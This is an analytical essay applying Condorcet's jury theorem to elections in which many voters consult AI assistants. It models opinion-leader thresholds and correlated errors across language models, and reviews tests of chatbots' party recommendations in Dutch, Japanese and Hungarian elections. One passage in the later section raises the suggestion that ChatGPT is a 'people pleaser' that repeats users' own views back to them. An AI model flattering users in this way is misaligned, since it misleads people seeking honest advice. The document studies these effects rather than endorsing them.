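Suppose 80 percent of questions are easy, with p = 0.6, and 20 percent are misleading, with p = 0.4. An individual voter is right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 percent of the time. This table compares the majority's reliability with what Condorcet's original theorem would give for independent voters who are each right 56 percent of the time.

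| Voters | 80% easy, 20% misleading | Simple independence, p = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 59% | 59% |
| 101 | 79% | 89% |
| 1,001 | 80% | 99.99% |

Adding more voters of the same kind beyond 1,001 leaves the first column at 80 percent, because a huge electorate gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

The difference between the columns comes from a weak correlation between voters' errors. Learning that one voter is wrong raises the probability that another is wrong from 44 percent to about 45.5 percent, a correlation ρ of roughly 0.03. Someone who compared voters two at a time might reasonably call them independent. This correlation would do little harm in a small committee, but in a national referendum it takes the majority from being almost certainly right to being wrong one time in five.

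The repaired theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent on a given problem, and it no longer guarantees that larger groups do better if newcomers are much less competent than existing members. Larger groups can also do worse even when most questions are easy. If voters were right 95 percent of the time on the easy 80 percent of questions and 45 percent of the time on the rest, a single voter would be right 85 percent of the time and a huge electorate only 80. The theorem doesn't specify the real share of easy questions, and nobody has a list of past elections marked right and wrong from which to estimate it.

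### An AI assistant as one more common cause

People's votes were never independent in Condorcet's simple sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared surroundings among the causes of correlation between votes, and all of these existed before computers. So premise 1 has to be weaker than it first appears. Majorities can be reliable without simple independence, as long as the influences that voters share usually lead them towards the better option.

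An AI assistant that millions of people consult is one more common cause of their votes, and its answers become part of the problem they face, just as newspaper reports and televised debates do. A critic of AI advice therefore has to show more than that it correlates votes. For a large electorate, the critic has to show that it turns more easy questions into misleading ones than misleading questions into easy ones.

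An assistant can make every voter more accurate on average and still make the majority right less often. In the earlier example, each voter was right 60 percent of the time on 80 easy questions and 40 percent of the time on 20 misleading ones. Suppose everyone then begins to consult the same assistant, which raises their accuracy to 80 percent on 75 of the questions. On the other 25, it gives them all the same bad information, and they are right only 40 percent of the time. The average voter is now right on 70 of the 100 questions, up from 56, but the majority in a very large electorate is right on 75, down from 80. The voters improved on questions that the majority already got right, so those gains didn't change the result, while on five other easy questions their accuracy fell below 50 percent and the majority became wrong.

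An assistant can also help the majority much more than it helps the average voter. Imagine one that is useless except on ten of the misleading questions, where it corrects a popular error often enough to raise p from 0.4 to 0.51. The average voter goes from 56 correct answers out of 100 to about 57, but the majority of a large electorate goes from 80 to 90, because most voters now answer those ten questions correctly. A small correction is therefore very valuable on a question that a narrow majority would otherwise get wrong.

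An assistant's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its effect on elections, which also depends on which questions it gets wrong. If Claude is wrong about a tax measure that voters already misunderstand, the error changes little, because the majority would have been wrong anyway. An equally serious error about a measure that 53 percent of voters would have judged correctly can change the result. Whether ChatGPT's uneven comparison of the West Virginia Senate candidates made that question misleading depends on what voters would have known without it. Most of them had probably already heard more about the sitting senator.

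Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion among voters does not threaten the kind of independence their theorem needs, and that it helps the majority if it makes voters more competent on the problems they face. They draw a similar conclusion about education. Under Condorcet's original theorem, education would hardly matter in a large electorate, because the majority would be almost certain to be right even if each voter were barely competent. Their conclusion is a reason to be hopeful about AI advice, which could educate voters cheaply. But an error in a popular assistant can reach voters everywhere in the same week, whereas a misleading speech at a town meeting reaches at most one town. Such an error has the strongest effect when voters simply copy the assistant's verdict, as voters copy opinion leaders in some mathematical models based on Condorcet's theorem.

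### Does politics have right answers?

The jury theorem assumes that one of the options is better. Some critics, including Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work, think that political choices have no correct answer. If they are right, a majority cannot be reliable or unreliable in making these choices, so AI advice cannot make it less reliable.

Dietrich describes two cases in which the assumption is natural. In one, the group has to answer a factual question, such as whether carbon dioxide emissions cause climate change. In the other, its members want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. For example, a group of friends might all want the cheaper of two day trips but disagree about which one is cheaper. Many political disputes partly fit the second case. Nearly everyone in a river town wants to avoid both floods and wasted money, even if they disagree about how to do it.

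Jury theorems are harder to apply to disputes about values, but they assume less than critics often suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard of correctness only has to be one that doesn't depend on the vote or on the discussion before it. Moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion would meet this condition, and so would a standard that a society had already constructed, such as the principles behind its constitution. Someone who thinks that value judgements are neither true nor false cannot apply the theorems to them. Nor can someone who thinks that a choice is right because the majority made it, since the majority would then be infallible by definition.

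A ballot question can leave it unclear whether voters are being asked for a preference or for a judgement that could be mistaken. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the British referendum of 2016, on whether the United Kingdom "should" remain in the European Union or leave it. Voters could take "should" to mean which option they preferred or which was better for the country, and different voters probably read it differently.

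The model can also apply when voters have different interests. Suppose each voter tries to work out which option is better for her own household, and the correct result is the one that is better for most households. If voters are competent about their own interests and their errors are independent enough, the majority will tend to choose the correct option, even though no voter was trying to work out what was better for most households. A shared adviser can lead the majority to the wrong option here too, for instance by wrongly telling every renter in a city that a housing measure would cap rents. One weakness of this standard is that it ignores how much each household gains or loses. A measure that saved 60 households ten dollars each and caused the other 40 to lose their homes would count as correct.

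Condorcet's model fits best when an election has two options and voters broadly share an aim but disagree mainly about what would happen. The county's water bond comes close to this, and the model still fits reasonably well if each resident votes on how the bond would affect her own household. The model also fits a vote on whether to recall a sheriff accused of taking bribes, because whether he took them is a question of fact and few voters want a corrupt sheriff.

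Contests between candidates fit the theorem less well. Voters in a presidential election may be judging honesty, ability, policy and party together, and some of these judgements are more plausibly correct or incorrect than others. Having more than two candidates is a smaller problem, because the political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's result to elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins. With three candidates, the result holds even if each voter independently picks the best one with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. Elections that divide parliamentary seats in proportion to votes are further from the model, since their purpose is to represent different views rather than to choose a single best option.

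The theorem fits the abortion measure worst, because it assumes a correct answer and some people deny that the measure's central moral question has one. On their view, voters can't be wrong about that question, with or without an assistant. But voters can still be wrong about what the measure would permit, and if an assistant misstates this to thousands of them, their errors will be correlated.

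## What happens to a majority when many voters follow one adviser

If some voters in a referendum copy one AI assistant's recommendation while everyone else decides alone, a wrong recommendation makes all the followers vote wrongly, but they may be too few to change the result. Political theorists have worked out how many followers it takes, using models in which some voters copy an opinion leader, an outside source that does not vote. In these models, the majority becomes about as reliable as its advisers, as premise 3 of the argument claims, once the followers pass a certain share of the electorate.

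### The model and its threshold

Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, used a symbol for the probability that a voter follows an opinion leader. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, later studied dependence among the parts of any system that works when most of its parts work, whether those parts are jurors or machine components. They assumed that the opinion leader was exactly as competent as the voters. Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of Many Minds*, let the leader's competence differ from the voters', as it surely does when the leader is an AI assistant.

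In the model, n voters choose between two options, one of which is better. Each voter's own judgement is correct with probability p, independently of the other voters' judgements. The adviser recommends the better option with probability q. Each voter follows the adviser with probability π and her own judgement with probability 1 − π.

If the adviser is right, a voter can be right by following it or by judging correctly herself, so she is right with probability

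π + (1 − π)p.

If the adviser is wrong, only voters who ignore it can be right, and the probability falls to

(1 − π)p.

Given the adviser's verdict, the votes are independent again, so in a large electorate the share of correct votes will be very close to one of these two numbers. The majority survives a wrong recommendation if the second number is above one half. Solving (1 − π)p > 1/2 for π gives

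π < (2p − 1)/2p.

When p is 0.55, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. It is this low because the followers only have to outnumber the better option's lead among the independent voters, which is small. If 80,000 people in an electorate of a million follow an adviser that is wrong, the other 920,000 split 506,000 to 414,000 in favour of the better option, which wins by 506,000 votes to 494,000. With 100,000 followers, the remaining 900,000 split 495,000 to 405,000, and the better option loses by 10,000 votes.

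Below the threshold, a large electorate is almost always right, even when the adviser is wrong. Above it, the majority is right exactly when the adviser is, which happens with probability q. The threshold depends only on p, the probability that a voter who doesn't follow the adviser is right. It is about 2 percent of voters when p = 0.51, 17 percent when p = 0.6 and 33 percent when p = 0.75. Even if p were close to 1, the threshold would be only about half the voters.

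Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, gives a more general bound, which covers any number of options and lets voters approve several of them. It uses Δp, the margin by which the average voter, judging alone, is more likely to approve the correct option than any given wrong one. In the worst case, a wrong adviser sends all its followers to the same wrong option, which gains π, while the correct option's lead among everyone else is (1 − π)Δp. The correct option stays ahead as long as

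π < Δp/(Δp + 1).

With two options, Δp is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and this becomes the threshold above.

Karge also gives a formula for electorates of limited size. With m options, the correct one wins with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) × [q × e^(−½nΔp²(1 − π)²) + (1 − q) × e^(−½n(Δp(1 − π) − π)²)].

The two terms in the square brackets cover the cases in which the adviser is right and wrong, and below the threshold both shrink towards zero as n grows. In one of Karge's examples, 100 voters choose among 20 options, with Δp = 0.4, q = 0.8 and π = 0.1, and the correct option wins at least 85 percent of the time. The formula is cautious. For 1,001 voters and two options, with p = 0.55, q = 0.9 and π = 0.05, it guarantees about 95 percent, while the true figure is about 99. (Karge's main use for it is to work out when a group less dependent on the leader beats an abler one.)

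### When a shared adviser helps

Now let voters be right only 45 percent of the time on their own, as they might be if a popular rumour about a ballot measure were false. Without an adviser, a large majority would almost always be wrong. With an adviser that is right, the better option gets π + (1 − π)p of the vote, and this exceeds one half when

π > (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p).

At p = 0.45, this share is again 1/11. If 100,000 voters in a million follow a correct recommendation, the other 900,000 cast 405,000 correct votes, and the better option wins with 505,000. If about 9 percent of voters follow the adviser, they can therefore correct the result when most other voters are wrong, just as they can make a competent electorate choose the worse option when the adviser is wrong.

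The table shows how often the majority is right when the adviser is right 90 percent of the time.

| Voters who follow (π) | p = 0.55, 1,001 voters | p = 0.55, 1,000,001 voters | p = 0.45, 1,001 voters | p = 0.45, 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 5% | 99% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| 10% | 94% | 90% | 56% | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the larger electorate, reliability jumps from one value to the other at the threshold. In the smaller one, chance blurs the change.

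Spiekermann and Goodin doubt that voters could do worse than a coin toss unless some common influence had misled them. If they are right, an electorate at p = 0.45 already has a bad opinion leader of some kind, and the voters who follow the assistant partly offset that leader's influence.

Real electorates face both kinds of question. In the earlier example with 80 easy questions (p = 0.6) and 20 misleading ones (p = 0.4), a large majority was right on 80 out of 100. The threshold for both kinds is 1/6, or about 17 percent. If more voters than that follow one adviser, the majority is right on exactly the questions that the adviser gets right. An adviser that is right 90 percent of the time would then raise the majority's reliability from 80 to 90 percent, and one that is right 70 percent of the time would lower it to 70. An assistant's accuracy should therefore be compared with the share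 of questions that the electorate would otherwise get right, which is unknown. Without that figure, premise 3 can establish that a heavily advised majority is as reliable as its adviser, but not that it is less reliable than it would otherwise be.

An adviser with few followers can change the outcome only when the vote is close. If 10 percent of voters follow one adviser, that adviser decides every two-way question on which between 44.4 and 55.6 percent of the voters would have been right on their own. If 5 percent do, the range narrows to between 47.4 and 52.6 percent.

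### Why a better adviser can make things worse

The model treats π and q as separate numbers, but people are more likely to follow advisers they trust. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) starts with perfectly rational voters who know how accurate they and the leader are. When a voter's own judgement conflicts with the leader's, she follows whichever is more accurate. So if q is even slightly higher than p, everyone follows the leader, and the majority is right with probability q however many people vote. If q is slightly lower, everyone ignores the leader, and the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right.

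Cato and Inoue then assume, more realistically, that better leaders merely attract more followers. In one example with 1,001 voters, voters are right 55 percent of the time on their own. If 20 percent of them follow a leader who is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 80 percent of the time. If 5 percent follow a weaker leader who is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 97 percent of the time.

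An improving assistant could have the same effect if its accuracy grew more slowly than its following. But Cato and Inoue's result depends on an electorate that would almost always be right without a leader. If voters without a leader would get only 80 percent of questions right because the rest are misleading, following a leader who is right 80 percent of the time does not make them less accurate.

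*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) describes a model by Mulligan (2024) in which a leader's influence makes voters both more competent and more dependent on one another. In that model some influence may be worthwhile, but unlimited influence is never best.

An adviser's influence also makes the size of a majority harder to interpret. Spiekermann and Goodin compare two cases. If voters in a large electorate judge independently and each has a 51 percent chance of choosing the better option, that option almost certainly wins, but by only about 51 to 49. If most voters instead follow a leader who is wrong, the worse option wins by a landslide. So a 70 percent vote for a water bond is weak evidence that the bond is a good idea, unless one knows how the voters came to support it.

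### When voters share evidence and still judge for themselves

A shared source can limit a majority's accuracy even if nobody copies a verdict. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a trial in which every juror sees the same witnesses and documents, and the facts of the crime affect the votes only through this evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

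For example, suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90 percent of cases and each juror reads it correctly 70 percent of the time. A juror who correctly reads misleading evidence reaches the wrong verdict. A single juror is then right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of the time, and a very large jury 90 percent. Adding jurors reduces the effect of misreadings but can't correct for misleading evidence. As Dietrich and List point out, even an enormous jury may therefore be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If that standard required 95 percent confidence and the case began at even odds, a thousand unanimous jurors could not meet it in this example.

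Voters who use an assistant only for research are in a similar position. If everyone in the county asks the same chatbot for a neutral summary of the $300 million water bond, and the summary leaves out the plant's running costs, each voter can weigh it against her own priorities and still do nothing to correct the omission. Asking for facts is no safer in this respect than asking for a recommendation, although it leaves more of the decision to the voter.

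But few voters get all their evidence from one place. Someone who has read the summary may also have seen last month's water bill or know an engineer at the plant. Dietrich and List's limit strictly applies only if everything a voter knows about the question came through the shared source. That is more plausible for a judicial race that no newspaper covers than for a presidential election.

### How many independent votes an electorate is worth

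A common way to measure the damage from shared influence is to ask how many independent votes would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Suppose every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, where ρ is 0 if one voter's being right is no clue to whether the other is, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If a single vote has variance v, the share of correct votes among n voters has variance

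(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent votes, it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of votes is n if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, it is one, consistent with Kaniovski and Zaigraev's remark that perfectly correlated jurors are statistically equivalent to one juror. For a million voters at ρ = 0.01, it is almost exactly 100. Adding another million hardly changes it, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

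A correlation of 0.01 between two voters would be hard to notice, like the weak correlation in the earlier example. According to *Bridging Dependence*, when the adviser and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation ρ equals π², where π is the share of voters who follow the adviser. Only 10 percent of voters would therefore have to follow one adviser to produce a correlation of 0.01.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, and it can be a poor guide to whether the majority is right. Take a million voters with p = 0.55 and an adviser who is also right 55 percent of the time. If 8 percent of voters follow the adviser, the effective number is about 156. If 10 percent follow, it is 100. The majority, however, goes from being almost always right to being right 55 percent of the time, because 8 percent is below the threshold and 10 percent is above it. A majority vote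 among about 100 independent voters would be right about 84 percent of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) cites earlier work by Serguei Kaniovski that makes the general point that the same competence and the same pairwise correlation are compatible with very different levels of majority accuracy.

### Which correlations are harmless

Strong influence within small groups does less harm to a majority's reliability than weak influence that reaches everyone. This is why a large electorate can be reliable even though friends, families and colleagues influence one another's votes far more strongly than ρ = 0.01. Suppose a million voters are divided into independent groups of 20, and everyone in a group always votes the same way. Each voter is perfectly correlated with 19 others and uncorrelated with the remaining 999,980. The average correlation over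 all pairs is only 0.000019, and the effective number of independent votes is 50,000. At p = 0.55, the majority would be right practically every time.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a general version of this using the covariance of voters' errors, which measures how far they tend to err in the same direction. If the average covariance between pairs of voters shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, and each voter is competent by some minimum margin, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. He credits the political economist Krishna Ladha with a similar result for two-option votes in 1992.

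Pivato applies the result to social networks. If voters are correlated only with their direct contacts, the electorate remains reliable as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. Even some networks with a few extremely well-connected people satisfy this condition. In his model, discussion is also harmless, provided no participant becomes too influential.

An assistant that advises a fixed share of the electorate doesn't meet Pivato's condition, because the average covariance stays the same however many people vote. If it advises 10 percent of voters in a town and 10 percent in a whole country, two randomly chosen voters are as likely to share its error in the country as in the town. By contrast, a local newspaper's readers make up a smaller share of the electorate as the electorate grows. In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, networks dominated by hubs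 produce stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which influence stays local, and a popular chatbot would be an unusually large hub.

But Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the majority to be reliable. When π is below the threshold, the condition fails because the adviser's followers keep the average covariance above zero in an electorate of any size, yet the majority in a large electorate is still almost always right. A critic of AI advice therefore has to show not only that the condition fails but also that the shared errors are large enough to reverse the majority's lead.

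Negative correlation between voters helps the majority, because they then tend to make different mistakes. Braha and de Aguiar explain that in Ladha's model, negative dependence between groups can raise the majority's accuracy even if some voters are poorly informed. Pivato argues that democracies can encourage negative correlation by exposing voters to opposing opinions, and considers this a strong argument for a free press. Rival parties may have the same effect, though he warns that the correlation inside each party could outweigh the benefit. By this reasoning, an assistant that gives supporters of both parties the same account of a candidate can remove errors that used to cancel out, as well as errors that did not.

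### Estlund's defence of opinion leaders

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that voters can follow a leader and still be independent of each other in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires, though he accepts that blind deference destroys independence. Suppose a New York Times reader votes as its editorials recommend seven times out of ten and thinks she can tell when to ignore them. If the editorials are right 70 percent of the time and her choice of when to follow them is no better than random, she is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

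Another reader may notice the paper's blind spots, or commercial pressures on it, and disagree mainly when it is wrong. Estlund says such a reader adds "some wisdom" to the leader's. He finds that when leaders and voters are both right more than half the time, voters can defer to a leader without violating independence if they are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. The second reader would have to raise her accuracy from 58 to 70 percent to match how often she agrees with the paper.

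In Estlund's main example, the leader is right 80 percent of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader 60 percent of the time and are right 60 percent of the time, up from 55 percent before they began to defer. They are both right exactly as often as two independent voters would be. Estlund concludes that deference can make voters more competent without making them dependent on each other, and so can make the majority more likely to be right. He imagines 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader. If the followers remain independent, they count as at least 9,980 voters, whereas blind followers might count as only 20.

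This result is much harder to extend to an electorate than Estlund suggests. In a second version of his example, each of two voters is right 62.5 percent of the time when the leader is right and 50 percent of the time when the leader is wrong. He says the voters are independent of each other in both cases and overall. But by his own figures, both voters are right 23.75 percent of the time when the leader is wrong, and independence would require 25 percent.

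The difference is small but unavoidable. A leader who makes both voters more accurate on the same questions gives them something in common, so their votes can be independent overall only if something else makes them disagree more than chance would. This is possible for two voters but not for a large crowd, because among any three people choosing between two options, at least two must agree. With the accuracies in this example, no more than 96 voters could all be uncorrelated. Estlund found it "hard to imagine any common mechanism" that would produce such offsetting patterns in real elections, and thought his second example showed that they were unnecessary.

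His distinction between blind and wise deference survives the objection, because the majority in a large electorate is reliable if voters are right more than half the time even when the adviser is wrong, and this doesn't require exact independence. Suppose two electorates use an assistant with q = 0.9. In the first, p is 0.55 and 20 percent of voters copy the assistant blindly, so voters are right 64 percent of the time when it is right and 44 percent when it is wrong. In the second, voters check its advice, and are right 62.5 percent of the time when it is right and 57.5 percent when it is wrong. The average voter is right 62 percent of the time in both, but if the electorates are large, the majority is right 90 percent of the time in the first and almost always in the second.

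### Do people defer wisely to AI?

Estlund's defence applies to AI assistants to the extent that people follow them less when the assistants are wrong. In a competent electorate, the π to compare with the threshold is the rate at which voters follow wrong advice. If users copied 30 percent of an assistant's correct recommendations and only 8 percent of its incorrect ones, an electorate with p = 0.55 would outvote the assistant's errors, despite relying on it heavily overall. An experiment could measure this difference by giving some voters a correct recommendation and others an incorrect one, then comparing how often voters in each group changed their vote. A survey of how often people take an assistant's advice would not show the difference.

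Checking an assistant's answers, as some of the voters described earlier did, should help. Rikki Powers checked some of Claude's links, and David Rand took his chatbot's results to friends who knew local politics. Such checks might catch a link to the wrong candidate's website or a false claim about a well-known local dispute. Omissions are harder to catch unless the assistant's answer discloses them, as ChatGPT's did for Adam Johnson.

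As discussed earlier, assistants can make errors fluently, and no rival can answer what they say in private conversations. Both make it harder for users to defer wisely. Users also tend to consult assistants on subjects they know little about, where they are least able to spot a mistake. Estlund's defence is therefore most promising when an assistant signals its uncertainty reliably. If it says "I found almost nothing on this candidate" mainly when its comparison is wrong, users can reduce π in those cases, even if its recommendations have not become more accurate.

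### Where assistants depart from the model

The opinion-leader model has one adviser, but voters can choose among several. Suppose there are three, each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If they always make the same mistakes, at least two are right 90 percent of the time, and having three brands is no better than having one. If half of each assistant's errors come from a source that misleads all three at once and the rest are independent, at least two are right about 94 percent of the time. How close real assistants come to either extreme depends on how similar their advice is, which has to be measured.

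The threshold also rises if assistants err independently. Let p be 0.55, and let 20 percent of voters follow AI advice, divided equally among three assistants. If two assistants are wrong and one is right, the correct assistant's followers and the unadvised voters still produce a correct majority. The majority goes wrong only when all three assistants do, which happens once in a thousand questions, compared with once in ten if all the advised voters follow one assistant. This protection depends on how users are distributed. If nearly everyone took advice and one assistant had 60 percent of the users, the other two assistants' users could not outvote its followers.

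A single assistant can also give different answers to the same question. In the model, an adviser that is wrong is wrong for everyone. But "right 90 percent of the time" could mean that on every question, a random tenth of users get bad advice. With p = 0.55 and π = 0.2, each voter would then be right 62 percent of the time on every question, with no shared errors, and the majority in a large electorate would almost always be right. If the assistant instead gives everyone the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, the average voter is just as accurate, but the majority is right only 90 percent of the time. A test that reports only average accuracy can't distinguish these two assistants.

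Advice tailored to each user can also weaken the correlation. If Johnson was right that ChatGPT is a people pleaser, some of its users are voting on their own opinions, repeated back to them. Suppose 15 percent of voters do what an assistant recommends, but half of them hear only their own view repeated. The effective π is then 7.5 percent, which is below the threshold at p = 0.55. Flattery protects the majority here only because the advice adds nothing to what these voters already think. Voters can still share an error, though, if an assistant adjusts its tone and recommendation to each of them but gives them all the same false figure for the cost of a housing measure.

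The model's followers are also a random sample of the electorate, which real users of AI are unlikely to be. Karge lets some people follow the leader more than others and finds that the guaranteed reliability depends only on the average tendency to follow, but this result assumes that followers and non-followers are equally competent. Suppose half of a large electorate is right 70 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent, for an average of 55. If only the less informed half takes advice, a wrong adviser changes the result when 12.5 percent of the whole electorate follows it, since many of those followers would have voted wrongly anyway. If only the better-informed half takes advice, about 7 percent is enough.

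Followers may also cluster by place and by question. An assistant that 5 percent of a state's voters follow might have 15 percent in a university town, enough to decide a close race for the town council but not one for governor. A voter may also ignore the assistant on the presidency, having decided months ago, but copy it on the school board. When voters know almost nothing about a race, p is close to one half and the threshold is close to zero, so a wrong recommendation can change the result with very few followers. These are also the races where people are most tempted to ask for a recommendation.

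## How similar the advice of different AI systems is

Having several competing assistants protects a majority from error only if the assistants make different mistakes. Companies build their assistants separately, but train them on much of the same text and let them search the same web. Most research on how much their errors overlap uses test questions with known answers, though a few studies have asked chatbots which party or candidate to vote for.

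### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven companies 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

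| Dataset | Majority of nine models | Majority if errors were independent | Best single model | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

The models' errors had an average correlation of between 0.33 and 0.39, so nine models carried about as much information as two or three independent ones. On MNLI, all nine agreed on 319 questions, and their shared answer was wrong on 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

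Models from different companies were almost as similar as models from the same company, with an average correlation of 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. If political questions are anything like these, a voter who checks Gemini's answer with Claude gets a much less independent second opinion than she might expect.

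People make correlated mistakes too, because some questions are hard for everybody. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, about twice as many as the nine models. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the correct answer was whatever most people had said. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

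Larger studies have also found that different models tend to give similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, while random choice would have given 33 percent. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice. One Google model and one from the company Writer made the same choice on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

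Polling many models does not ensure a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not have known which one.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors, even when they came from different companies. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, so two of them can be wrong together less often even when their errors are more correlated. For example, if two older models are each wrong on 30 percent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they are both wrong on about 17 percent of questions. If two newer models are each wrong on 5 percent and the correlation is 0.6, they are both wrong on about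 3 percent.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of shared error, because two assistants could describe a water bond in nearly the same words and both be right. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write 50 metaphors each about time, and reported that the results formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues examined a related set of responses supplied by Jiang's team. They found rivers in 90 percent of the responses and weaving in only 3 percent, along with many less common images. They also objected that Jiang's team had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less alike, and had collected no answers from people. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but they leave open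 whether models are converging.

None of these studies measured votes or voting advice, but their results suggest how real assistants might perform in the earlier example, where three assistants are each right 90 percent of the time. If an occasional shared source of error gives their mistakes a correlation of 0.39, at least two of the three are right about 95 percent of the time. That is closer to the figure for independent errors than to the figure for identical errors. Competition between equally good assistants would still help, but less than it seems to.

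### Leaning towards the same parties

A chatbot may recommend the wrong party because it is biased towards certain parties, because its answers vary at random, or because it gets a fact wrong. These causes affect a majority vote differently, but tests of voting advice often don't separate them. A bias shared by several chatbots pushes all their users in the same direction, while random variation affects each user separately and partly cancels out. A factual error may be limited to one chatbot or come from a web page that they all use.

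Before the October 2025 parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, questionnaires that match voters to parties by a published method (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). According to Firstpost, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and the authority gave them voter profiles based on such questionnaires. In over 56 percent of cases, the chatbots' top match was either the PVV (Geert Wilders's far-right party) or GroenLinks-PvdA (an alliance of Greens and Labour). For one chatbot, the figure was over 80 percent.

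University of Amsterdam (2025) adds that the chatbots almost never suggested some parties, including the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose positions matched the party's perfectly. If the profiles had been spread evenly over the ten parties mentioned in its summary, the two favourites should have come top about 20 percent of the time. But the chatbots differed from one another in ways the pooled figure doesn't show. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other three named one of the two favourites in only about 48 percent of cases on average.

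The two favourites are also on opposite sides of the political spectrum, so chatbots that send right-wing voters to the PVV and left-wing voters to GroenLinks-PvdA may barely change the balance between left and right. But the parties in between would lose seats, because the Netherlands allocates seats in proportion to votes.

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, ran a much larger test and analyzed each model separately. In the last week of Japan's 2026 election campaign, they sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had to choose one of eleven parties. Each profile gave a gender and a region, and nearly all included an opinion on one issue. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the probability that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage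 points, depending on the model.

The Communist Party was a correct match for these voters, but so were two smaller left-wing parties with the same position. The models resolved the tie the same way, which could move many votes from one left-wing party to another even if every answer is correct.

Models that gave nearly the same advice on the constitution disagreed on other issues. When the voter took a left-leaning view of relations with China, GPT-5 Mini recommended the Communist Party about two-thirds of the time, while Grok recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party more than 60 percent of the time.

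The results also show that a chatbot's own opinions are a poor guide to its advice. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) had chatbots fill in a Danish election quiz, and all of them landed at or left of the centre. But when Japanese voters gave no opinion, three of Miyazaki and Hall's five models recommended the Liberal Democrats far more often than the Communists.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the models' preference for the Communist Party to which sources are available online. The party's website and newspaper are free to read, while major Japanese news organisations block AI companies' software from collecting their articles. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 Mini cited party websites most and Grok cited national newspapers most, yet both recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters. When Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test on four of the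 models without web search, the pattern weakened in two but didn't disappear in any.

### Answers that change from one run to the next

Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* describes a test that the rights organisation Liberties ran during Hungary's 2026 election campaign. Researchers took questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting questionnaire, and wrote five profiles, each matching one party's positions exactly. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini every profile 20 times each, asking ten times for a recommendation and ten times for percentage matches, for 200 answers in all. Both systems often failed to pick the matching party, and the same prompt could produce different scores and even a different list of parties.

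Repeating each prompt can show whether an error is random or one that all similar voters would get. If a chatbot names the wrong party in three runs out of ten, seven out of ten similar voters would probably get good advice and outvote the rest.

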